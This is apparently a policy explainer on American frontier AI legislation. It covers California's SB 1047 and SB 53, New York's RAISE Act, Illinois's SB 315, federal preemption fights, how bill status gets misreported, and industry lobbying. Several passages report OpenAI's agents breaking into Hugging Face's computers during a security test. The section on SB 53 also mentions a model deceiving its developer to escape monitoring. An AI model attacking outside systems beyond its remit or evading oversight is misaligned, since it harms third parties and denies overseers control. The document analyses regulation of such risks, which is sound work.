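The best explanation is that all three laws impose weaker duties than SB 1047 would have, and two governors effectively insisted on this. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and later signed a weaker bill. Hochul agreed to sign only if the bill was rewritten. Illinois fits slightly less well because its legislators added paperwork and outside scrutiny, but they still didn't specify how safe a model has to be. The highest fine is about 0.6 percent of a year's revenue for a developer just above the revenue threshold, and trivial for the leading companies.

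Support from AI companies made passage easier, but it wasn't always necessary. New York's legislature passed the June text despite heavy lobbying, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only in the last month of the session. This explanation is also hard to separate from the first. Supporters of SB 53 told legislators that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", which would give companies a good reason not to fight the bill.

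The expert report had a large influence in California, where it gave Wiener a structure to follow and Newsom the evidence he had said was missing. It influenced New York and Illinois mostly indirectly, through wording those states took from SB 53. Legislators used the report's ideas about disclosure, incidents and whistleblowers, but California dropped the outside evaluator even though the experts had called outside evaluations a key tool.

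Several politicians said they acted because the federal government had not, including Pritzker, who said many in Congress were "captive to special interests". There is less evidence that they were rushing to pass laws before the federal government could preempt them. Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week after President Trump issued an order against state AI laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted, but by then she had been negotiating for some time.

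The prospect of many different state laws probably influenced the companies more. Companies that expect some regulation would rather follow one set of rules than fifty, so once California had passed SB 53, they had a reason to support copies of it in other states and to resist additions. In April 2026, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told an Illinois Senate committee that three states with matching rules could create "a de facto national direction of travel". Kudon complained that Illinois's audits broke an understanding that all three states would follow one framework.

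Illinois also protected its audit requirement against a future federal standard. All three laws let a state agency accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule, but only Illinois requires that rule to include audits at least as rigorous as its own, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Greater public concern is the weakest of the usual explanations. Most Californians in the 2024 joint poll already supported SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it. A 2023 survey that Bommasani and colleagues cite found that 48 percent of Californians were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 percent were optimistic or excited. This shows that people were uneasy before the first bill, but it doesn't show that concern rose between the first and the second.

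Events may have made a difference in Illinois. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because of its ability to find software vulnerabilities, and Didech cited it as an example of why the state needed a law. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act were already law by then.

### What has SB 53 changed so far?

Eleven months after SB 53 took effect, there is still little official evidence about how it works. California's Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first annual summary of incident reports until January 1, 2027. The figures will be anonymous and combined, so outsiders may not learn which company reported what. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on updating the law's definitions are due by the same date.

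Anthropic, OpenAI and others had published frameworks before the law existed, so it is hard to credit the law for them. But California can now fine a large developer for ignoring its own framework. How often it does so will depend partly on money. The state's Department of Justice told legislators that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year, and that it couldn't do the work without new funding.

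The wording of the Illinois law, which follows the same template, helps explain why SB 53 did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Losing control of a model or having its weights altered counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt or killed. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it is large enough to meet the law's definition of such a risk. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Agents that attack another company's computers during a security test without injuring anyone don't clearly fit any of these categories.

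The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have been more likely to cover the episode. It counted a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident if the behavior gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. New York dropped that wording when it adopted California's definitions.

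Developers can't escape the New York or Illinois law by moving their offices to another state. The RAISE Act applies to developers that make their models available in New York, wherever they are based, and Illinois requires a disclosure statement from any large developer that deploys a frontier model there. To avoid both laws, a company would have to stop serving customers in those states, and Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states with safety laws together make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. Opponents overlooked this when they warned that developers would leave. Bos, echoing Google's 2024 warning about California, predicted in 2026 that frontier development would leave Illinois for "more hospitable jurisdictions".

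OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the most to lose, acted in 2026 as though they could live with the rules. Less than five months after SB 53 took effect, both supported a stricter law in Illinois, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. Their support is hard to reconcile with the idea that SB 53 was driving them away. It is weaker evidence about smaller laboratories or where investors will put new money. It also does not yet show how companies will respond to mandatory audits, which no American frontier developer will face under state law before 2028.

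## Who wants federal law to override state AI laws, and why has Congress not agreed?

Congress could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one takes place. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can override state rules on AI whenever both chambers agree on a bill. Since 2025, supporters of preemption have tried a ten-year ban on state AI rules, a clause in the annual defense bill, an executive order, a set of White House recommendations and two bipartisan House proposals, but Congress has not enacted any of these measures.

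Preemption can set a federal ceiling, which stops states from going further than Congress has, or a federal floor, which displaces only weaker state rules and lets states add to it. Nearly all the conflict has been over ceilings.

### The case for one national rule

A developer normally releases the same model in every state, so it must satisfy the strictest state on each point. This is easy when the rules differ only in degree. For example, a company that reports an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline. Compliance gets expensive when states define a risk differently or require separate audits of the same model. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, gave this as a reason for uniform standards in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

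The three existing frontier AI laws are weak evidence that differing state rules burden companies, because New York and Illinois largely copied California's law. The companies have a better argument about the laws that other states might pass next.

Another argument for a federal override is that when a large state sets a strict rule for a product sold nationwide, people elsewhere live with a rule they had no vote on. Companies that want uniform rules need Congress to act because courts offer them only limited help. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected pork producers' challenge to a California law on how farmers house their pigs, even though most of those pigs are raised in other states.

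National security is the strongest argument for federal involvement, because federal agencies have classified intelligence about weapons and cyberattacks that states lack. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) adds that the federal government has far more regulatory expertise than the states, and that it should start now because expertise takes years to build. Bullock points out that Illinois's audit law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules, even though auditors will depend on the companies that pay them. Similarly, xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a cursory safety framework, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one.

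But this is an argument for having a federal law, not for overriding state laws. The Commerce Department could license auditors and set minimum standards for frameworks while Illinois and California kept their own laws.

### The case for leaving states free

Supporters of state power first point to Congress's record. The Future of Privacy Forum observed in June 2026 that members had introduced many AI bills but enacted little. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a leader of Public First, told Roll Call that states had been a "backstop for tech accountability" for two decades while Congress stalled.

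Congress has also relied on state laws for much of its drafting. Bullock found that some transparency provisions in the June federal draft came almost word for word from SB 53, a law the draft would have overridden.

The most important objection to a ceiling is that it would block future state laws. State legislators have found it much easier to pass AI laws than members of Congress have. If Congress passed a modest law and barred states from adding to it, the country might be stuck with rules written for the models of 2026. Keeping state laws also protects against a federal agency failing to enforce federal law. Bullock noted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety, and Lutnick's department would run most of the proposed federal systems.

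A floor also has a drawback, since companies would still face different rules in different states. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". That is a reasonable test for a ceiling, and the first attempts fell far short of it.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by one vote. The bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws aimed specifically at AI, with almost no federal rules to replace them.

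Republicans put the ban on state AI laws in a budget bill because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate, where they held 53 seats and most legislation needs 60 votes. But under the "Byrd rule," senators can strip out provisions of a budget bill that don't really affect the budget. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the Senate Commerce Committee tried to get around that rule in June by making the ban a condition for federal broadband money. A state could keep its AI laws if it gave up the funding.

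The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz (R-TX), led the effort, with support from the White House and much of the technology industry. Opponents included Democrats, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Marsha Blackburn (R-TN), whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Cruz and then abandoned it. On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis (R-NC) voting no.

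Senators were less united than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision once it was clear he had lost. The fight exposed a lasting division among Republicans. Cruz, House leaders and Trump's advisers saw state rules mainly as a burden on an industry competing with China. Blackburn, Josh Hawley and many governors distrusted the big technology companies and didn't want to give up their states' powers to benefit them.

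### The defense bill and the executive order

Congress passes a defense authorization bill every year, so it is an attractive place for provisions that can't pass alone. In November 2025 Trump called for a single federal standard, and House Republican leaders tried to put preemption in the defense bill. Some Republicans wanted a compromise that would let states protect children and prevent fraud, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Democrats and Republican critics of the technology industry opposed the plan, and the leaders dropped it in early December.

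Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order on December 11, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so he relied on lawsuits and financial pressure.

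The order had some effect. The Justice Department joined xAI's case against Colorado's law on AI discrimination, and Colorado has since replaced that law with a milder one. But it didn't stop Hochul from signing the RAISE Act eight days later, or Illinois from passing the strictest of the three frontier laws the following spring.

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework. The administration asked lawmakers to protect children and to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI, and advised them not to create a new federal AI regulator. The framework didn't include a bill or secure the 60 Senate votes that preemption needed. Representative Jay Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. He found one only after the administration's reason for opposing regulation had begun to weaken.

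### Mythos, export controls and the summer's incidents

According to Bullock, the administration mostly dismissed warnings about national security risks from AI until April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities. Senior officials then talked about balancing innovation and safety, and even considered requiring approval before models are released, as for new drugs. At the start of June, Trump signed an order creating voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The National Security Agency was to lead the evaluation of the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

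The reviews soon no longer looked entirely voluntary. On June 12 the administration used its export-control powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. Bullock writes that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. He takes no position on whether the danger justified the order, but he objects to the improvised process.

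After the June episode, the alternative to a federal safety bill was a system in which the administration could take a company's product off the market overnight without a hearing, rather than one with no federal rules. That made a law with clear criteria and a right to challenge decisions look better to companies.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That month, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. Rep. Whitesides's office presented a bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as a direct response. It would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) track how far AI systems can develop their successors without human help.

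### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan published their 269-page discussion draft on June 4 with four other House members from both parties. Obernolte had supported the ten-year moratorium. Trahan, who had favored stronger oversight, wrote that she decided to back the draft because of Mythos.

Obernolte had accepted safety frameworks, incident reports, licensed auditors and fines of up to $1 million a day. The draft would also have made CAISI a regulator with $100 million a year. In return, Trahan had accepted a three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. A document from her office acknowledged that the freeze would displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and described those laws as "federalized".

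It is harder to say how many other laws the freeze would have displaced. The draft exempted laws on the use of AI, but its definition of development covered everything from choosing a model's training objectives to deciding whether it was safe to release. Bullock expected courts to judge a state law by what it does, whatever its label. In 2012, the Supreme Court considered a California ban on the *sale* of meat from pigs that couldn't walk. The Court struck down the ban as it applied to federally regulated slaughterhouses, because it effectively regulated the slaughterhouses themselves. Similarly, a state rule on chatbots might count as a rule on development if a company could comply only by retraining its model.

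By that reasoning, the freeze would almost certainly have covered a Texas ban on developing AI with intent to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps many state laws on children's chatbots. The draft contained no child-safety rules to replace them. As a result, groups with little interest in frontier AI came to oppose the draft.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Their commission on AI said the draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment". Americans for Responsible Innovation was already running advertisements in Trahan's home state. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* also reported opposition from industry and labor groups. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the outlet that the draft "replaces a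 state floor with a federal ceiling".

Bullock disagreed with the commission. He thought the draft contained the best federal framework anyone had published, and that its critics hadn't offered a serious alternative. But he judged that the draft would do more harm than good unless its preemption was narrower.

### How the FRONTIER Act changed the trade

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower version of their draft that kept its oversight of frontier models and dropped most of the rest. It would have overridden state laws only on transparency, outside audits and incident reports. State laws protecting minors and state rules for businesses that use AI would have remained in force.

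*Congress moves at tech pace* (Parshall, 2026) analyzes the bill, which sorted developers into three tiers. Parshall runs the Canary Institute for AI Policy, which was preparing comments for the bill's sponsors. Every company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations had to publish transparency reports and report incidents within 72 hours, down from 15 days in the draft. Larger developers also needed a safety framework and an annual audit. The largest, about five companies, had to hire a licensed outside organization to assess them continuously.

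The bill would also have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. An order would have lasted 45 days at first and 90 days once final, and the government would have had to prove its case at a quick hearing. No other federal official, including the president, could have restricted a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. The bill would therefore have limited the administration's power as well as the companies', and made a repeat of the June order much harder to justify.

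Parshall also found serious gaps. The new office in charge of the system would have had no money of its own and no power to demand documents. The whistleblower protections in the June draft had disappeared.

The bill's preemption was narrower but apparently permanent. The bill had no provision for what would happen if a court struck down its federal duties, so the states' laws might have stayed suspended with nothing in their place. AVERI, the auditing institute, asked Congress not to displace state laws until the federal replacements were ready.

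Even so, many critics changed their minds. In *What They're Saying*, published by the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Bullock called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Nathan Calvin of Encode thought it was meaningfully better than the draft. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, liked it because it left everyone alone except a handful of companies. Trahan's office chose favorable comments, but several of them listed remaining faults, and Bullock had opposed the earlier text in print. Their reaction suggests that much of the resistance in June was to how broad the preemption was, and that many safety groups would accept some preemption in return for strong enough federal rules.

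### Why nothing passed before the election

In September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their own products might threaten human existence. Senators from both parties were already negotiating a bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that they might introduce it the following week. The next day, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* described a dispute over how far the bill should go.

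On September 14, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the negotiators wanted AI companies to owe a duty of care, much as under SB 1047, and the government to have the power to block unsafe models. But the draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Two days later, in the letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, the coalition led by consumer and safety groups asked the Senate not to trade strong state laws "for weaker federal standards".

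The talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The dispute was over "how far to go," which may have referred partly to preemption but could just as well have referred to the duty of care or the power to block models.

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a separate bill a year earlier. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the bill would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to an Energy Department program for testing before release. The senators asked for a vote but didn't get one.

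Republican leaders used their power to stop all of this. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that ran past the election, and warned against rules that would "smother American innovation". Trump posted that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX", Solender reported. He also suggested that the industry's leaders were asking for regulation that would ruin them.

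The post is hard to reconcile with the actions of his administration, which had restricted one of the most capable models in June and was still reviewing new ones before release. One possible explanation is that the White House had accepted government control over dangerous models but preferred to exercise it without a statute. That would also explain why it was in no hurry for a bill that limited its discretion.

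### The three bills of December

Democrats won both chambers in November. In early December, Democratic sponsors put forward a revised FRONTIER Act and two new proposals. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

| | FRONTIER Act, July text | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
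| Safety standards | Developers publish their own frameworks | No binding federal standards | Government approval before release | Binding standards set by the government |
| Evaluators | Outside auditors; licensed organizations for the largest developers | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government employees inside the companies |
| Power to stop a model | Temporary suspension for imminent catastrophic risk | Government can block dangerous models | Government can withhold approval | Commerce Secretary can block a release and issue emergency orders |
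| Stronger state laws | Displaced in three areas | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Main sponsors | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Trahan (D) | Schiff (D) | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) |

The bills differ in what happens if the government does not act. Under a power to block, a model can go on sale unless the government objects, so an overworked agency may miss a dangerous one. MONITOR's licensing system requires government approval before any model goes on sale, so an overworked agency delays safe models too, and a hostile agency could leave an application undecided.

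They also differ on who does the testing. Government evaluators don't need to please the companies they examine, which avoids the conflict of interest in paid audits. But the government would have to hire people whom AI companies pay very well. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Adam Schiff had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies, and the MONITOR Act, which he sponsored, relies on outside organizations.

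The SAFE AI Act would require the earliest tests, before a company uses a model internally. This is an advantage because a check made only before public release comes too late for a model that attacks outsiders during internal testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July. But with the act's 18-month delay, evaluators would not start work until September 2028 even if Congress passed it in March 2027. Officials could issue the act's emergency orders almost immediately, but until the evaluators started, officials would have to decide when to use those orders without the act's tests.

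The bill's one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, supports it partly because it "leaves room for Utah and other states" to write their own safeguards, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. In 2025, defending state power only gave some Republicans a reason to oppose preemption, but now it also gives them a reason to support federal regulation.

### Can any of them become law?

The leading AI companies no longer oppose federal rules in general. In the week the new bills appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for standards to keep people in control of AI. Anthropic withdrew its support for the broad preemption in its own leaked draft and has since promised to back federal rules that mainly set a minimum. These positions don't commit either company to licensing, government evaluators or the SAFE AI Act's liability rules. These three measures are the most likely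 to cost the companies money.

Investors seem more worried. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) connects a $2.5 trillion fall in technology shares to the midterm results. But the new Congress will also influence how many data centers companies can build, so the fall doesn't clearly show what investors think of the safety bills.

From January, Democrats will decide which bills get hearings and votes. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would normally become its chair. In October she published her own principles, which include a role for the federal government in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). In the House, Ted Lieu has privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI.

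But Democrats will need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. The three December bills have fewer Republican supporters than July's weaker bill. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of them. Obernolte is still talking to Trahan but hasn't signed on to her new version. The sponsors could drop preemption partly because they hadn't yet had to win Republican votes.

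Preemption is therefore likely to return as a bargaining chip, since many Republicans and companies want it more than any other concession. The July bill offers a possible compromise in which federal rules would replace state laws on the same narrow subjects and leave everything else to the states. Supporters of state laws could make that safer by insisting that preemption begin only when the federal system is working and end if a court strikes that system down. Trump's position is harder to predict. A veto would leave him with the improvised powers his administration has used since June and the state laws he has spent a year trying to remove.

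## What happens when people misstate where a bill stands?

Anyone can look up how far a bill has got, but people on both sides of the debate still get this wrong. The best-documented case dates from late April 2024, when word spread online that California was "fast tracking" SB 1047.

### The "fast-tracked" bill

It isn't clear who started the claim. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047*, called it "disputed and seemingly incorrect" on May 2 but didn't name a source. The most likely source is Brian Chau, executive director of the Alliance for the Future, who posted a thread against the bill on April 28. Mowshowitz rebutted several of Chau's other claims and complained that prominent people had shared them.

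The legislative record has no sign that SB 1047 was fast-tracked. According to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024), Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, and no committee could act on it before March 9. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 9–0 on April 2, and the Governmental Organization Committee approved it 11–0 on April 23. The text changed twice between those votes. According to a transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024), Wiener told the second committee that he had agreed to amendments after a discussion with the first committee's chair. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for the April 2 hearing, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), marks the bill "Urgency: No", meaning it would not take effect as soon as the governor signed it.

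When the claim spread, the bill still had to get through the Senate Appropriations Committee, the full Senate, the Assembly's committees and the full Assembly before it could reach Newsom. On May 6, the Appropriations Committee put the bill on its "suspense file", where it holds bills that would cost the state money until it decides on them together. The Senate voted on May 21, 104 days after Wiener introduced the bill. Illinois legislators moved much faster two years later, passing SB 315 through both chambers within 16 days of seeing the new text.

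The claim was still easy to believe. Nobody on either committee had voted no, and few people outside Sacramento had been following the bill. Someone who first heard of it in the last week of April could reasonably have felt it had appeared suddenly.

In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener (2024) replied on May 20 that the bill was going through the usual process, with more than three months left for amendments. He had published an outline the previous September to collect comments. This was accurate, but the Senate passed the bill the next day, which is unlikely to have reassured people who had just started reading it.

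By then many people had objected. Mowshowitz described the objections as a reaction to the "fast tracked" claim, but he also reported that the bill's odds had not changed on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. Play-money odds are rough evidence, but they suggest that people already following the bill learned nothing new from the claim.

Some of the new critics were useful because they pointed out the loophole for retraining another company's model, which legislators started to close in June. Chau was one of them, and Mowshowitz gave him credit for it.

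Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who runs the company Answer.AI, sent the bill's authors *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (Howard, 2024) the day after Chau's thread. In June, he argued in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) that the law should regulate AI systems, the finished products people use, instead of the models inside them. The Assembly's privacy committee then told him that the drafters had intended this, but an error in a definition had changed the meaning.

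The uproar also won the bill a supporter in Scott Alexander, who had been skeptical partly because people on Twitter were saying it would ban open-source AI or even all AI. After reading Mowshowitz's analysis, he concluded in Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* that it was "actually a pretty good bill".

### Common mistakes about a bill's status

Critics often attack a version of a bill that legislators have already changed. On August 9, 2024, CalChamber repeated Lofgren's complaint that SB 1047 would make companies follow federal guidance "which does not yet exist", although legislators had softened that requirement in June. Howard was unlucky, because Wiener amended the bill the day after Howard wrote his first submission.

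Reporters sometimes call a proposal a bill before anyone has introduced it. Tech Times headlined its June 2026 story on the Great American AI Act "Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years", but the text was a discussion draft and had not frozen any state protections. Kelley (2026) described the draft's status correctly and used the right tense in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. In September, Stanciuc (2026) counted three AI bills in Congress in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, although Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would not introduce his until the next day. Federal bills have numbers, such as H.R. 9925, but the SAFE AI Act doesn't have one yet.

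Committee approval is easy to mistake for passage, partly because people in Washington use the same verb for both. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2024) correctly reported that the House Science Committee "passed nine AI bills" on September 11, 2024, but a hurried reader might think the full House had passed them. One of the nine, the CREATE AI Act, died when that Congress ended in January 2025. In July 2024, Axios (2024) had reported that a Senate committee's approval of several AI bills was setting up Senate votes in September. One of those bills, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on nonconsensual intimate images, became law only in May 2025, after its sponsors reintroduced it in the next Congress.

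Saxena reported on September 17, 2026, that 11 AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer and none had reached the floor. The House had passed a bill on data centers' energy costs the day before. A writer who counted that as an AI bill could have truthfully reported that the House was acting on AI. St. George (2026), in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, avoided this confusion by treating AI regulation and data center costs as separate subjects.

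Companies that complain about a "patchwork" of state laws sometimes count bills that never pass. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) replied that of 1,065 state AI bills active in 2025, only 219 had become law. But it made the opposite mistake by treating the other 846 as failures, even though its figures stopped on August 11. On that date, SB 53 was still before the California legislature and the RAISE Act was waiting for Governor Hochul's signature. Both became law before the end of the year.

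An executive order doesn't repeal state laws, though events can make it look that way. Four months after Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, Colorado agreed not to enforce its law on AI discrimination, which had not yet taken effect. It agreed because of a lawsuit that xAI had brought and the Justice Department had joined. Other states kept legislating. Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), whose title correctly describes the order as an attempt, reported in June that states were increasingly doing what Trump had warned them against.

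A governor's signature may not settle a law's contents. Senator Gounardes announced "Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law" when Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The text she signed still contained the ban on unsafe releases and the high fines that she and the sponsors had agreed to drop. She didn't sign those changes until March, so anyone who relied on the December text would have prepared for provisions that were later removed.

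The remaining mistake is to say too early that a bill will become law. In June 2024, Midha and Harris (2024), in *California's Senate Bill 1047*, told listeners of an Andreessen Horowitz podcast that an Assembly vote on the bill in August "would cement it into law". They left out the governor, who later vetoed the bill. Chau's newsletter, From the New World, also described the bill as "on its way to becoming law" after the Senate vote. When the Assembly did approve the bill, Bloomberg's Ghaffary (2024) was more careful, calling the vote "a critical hurdle" in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing 'severe harm'*.

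Bills that look dead can also come back. In early 2026, SB 315 was an old Illinois bill with a placeholder title, and by July it was the strictest frontier AI law in the country. House leaders were trying to revive preemption within months of the Senate's 99–1 vote against it. In September 2026, senators of both parties said no AI bill would move soon. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed Congress's other unfinished work and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" He was right about the weeks before the election, but the bills can still pass until this Congress ends on January 3.

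### Do these mistakes change what people do?

The "fast tracked" claim is the best evidence that false urgency brings out opponents. Mowshowitz, who followed the argument as it happened, linked the objections to the claim. Wiener wrote in his May letter that he had met with people from startups, universities and the open-source community since online attention rose, and that he was considering changes to two of the bill's main definitions. Some of the new critics were still useful to the opposition later, when Chamber of Progress listed Howard and three others who had objected that spring among the bill's opponents.

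We can only infer how much of this the false claim caused. A second committee had approved the bill just five days before Chau's thread, so some people were probably reacting to real progress. Many critics also objected to what the bill would do, and they would have raised those objections eventually. The claim may mainly have led them to object sooner, which also helped Wiener because he heard about the flaws while he could still fix them.

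In August, Chau conceded in From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* that the latest amendments had "genuinely improved" the bill, but argued that they should have come in April and accused Wiener of holding them back to win favorable attention. Wiener had already amended the bill in April, May and June, though he left some of the biggest concessions until August.

Supporters also use deadlines, and can get them wrong. Before an Assembly committee hearing on August 15, 2024, one appeal asked Californians to spend five minutes helping to save SB 1047. It linked to a campaign document but warned that some of its dates were wrong. A supporter who relied on that document might have called a legislator after the vote.

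Companies plausibly negotiate once they think a law is inevitable, but the evidence is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's bill after two other large states had passed similar laws, and OpenAI's representative spoke about the value of matching rules. That fits the theory, although both companies had other reasons to support the bill. Anthropic's behavior in 2024 doesn't fit, since Amodei says he negotiated over SB 1047 because the bill was in danger of a veto.

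There is even less evidence that promises of a federal law persuade governors to wait. OpenAI and several members of Congress asked Newsom to leave the subject to the federal government, and he vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53 a year later. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order, and Pritzker cited Congress's failure to act as a reason for signing SB 315. However, these governors all had bills on their desks, and if the promise of a federal law stopped legislators elsewhere from writing one, there would be no veto message explaining why.

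### How to check a bill's status

The official page for a bill usually shows how old the current text is, what happened last, and what has to happen next. California's legislature publishes such a page for every bill, and LegiScan reproduces the list of actions. The table shows what a reader could have learned about SB 1047 on the day of Chau's thread and after the veto.

| | April 28, 2024 | After the veto |
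|---|---|---|
| Current text | Amended April 16 | The version that reached Newsom after the final vote on August 29 |
| Last action | April 26: hearing set for May 6 | September 29: "Consideration of Governor's veto pending" |
| Next required step | A vote in the Senate Appropriations Committee | A two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto |

The April answers would have been enough to refute the "fast tracked" claim. The bill's next hearing was eight days away, in its third Senate committee, and the Assembly hadn't started on the bill.

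Comparing the date of a bill's text with the date of a vote also shows whether legislators voted on that version. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a September 11, 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists a 37–0 Senate vote alongside text amended on September 5. The Senate had cast that vote in May, before the Assembly added the bill's main duties. The Senate would have to vote again if the Assembly passed the new text, which 8 senators ended up opposing.

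The last line of SB 1047's history is easy to misread because "pending" makes the bill sound as if it were still under consideration. The legislature never took up the veto, and the bill died when the two-year session ended on November 30, 2024. Unofficial trackers can add to the confusion. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) labels the bill "Active" directly above the date of the veto. FastDemocracy lists "Became Law" as the last stage of the bill's progress, and the only sign that SB 1047 never reached it is the lack of a date, which every other stage has.

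## How do companies lobby on these bills, and does it work?

A bill's official history records votes and dates, but it rarely shows who suggested a clause or persuaded a legislator to drop one. Much of that happens in private meetings.

Professional lobbyists in Washington must register, and they or their employers report every quarter what they earned or spent. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, about three for every five members of Congress. A lobbyist usually starts by meeting a legislator's technology aide, then explains what a clause would cost the client and offers replacement wording.

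Companies can easily get meetings with elected officials. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) quotes an expert who said officials "kind of have to meet" lobbyists, because refusing looks like a snub. Companies also hire people who already know the legislators. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. One interviewee linked the hire to the extra seat, though Microsoft was important enough to AI that it might have had two seats anyway.

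In one example of a company's request becoming an amendment, Anthropic objected to SB 1047's Frontier Model Division, and Wiener removed it a month later. An expert told Wei and colleagues that companies can have even more influence before a bill is drafted, because the first text determines what everyone argues about afterward. This may be why Anthropic's leaked federal draft caused such alarm.

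### Trade associations and their silent members

A trade association can oppose a bill on behalf of companies that never take a public position. In the summer of 2024, a California committee listed Google as opposed to SB 1047 unless amended, IBM as opposed, and Meta as having "concerns". But Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were also either lobbying against the bill or members of groups that were, including TechNet, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress.

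Transformer added that a member may not agree with everything its association says. Anthropic soon showed this by partly changing its position on the bill. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 315, which several trade associations opposed. A company's membership in an association is therefore poor evidence of what it wants from a particular bill.

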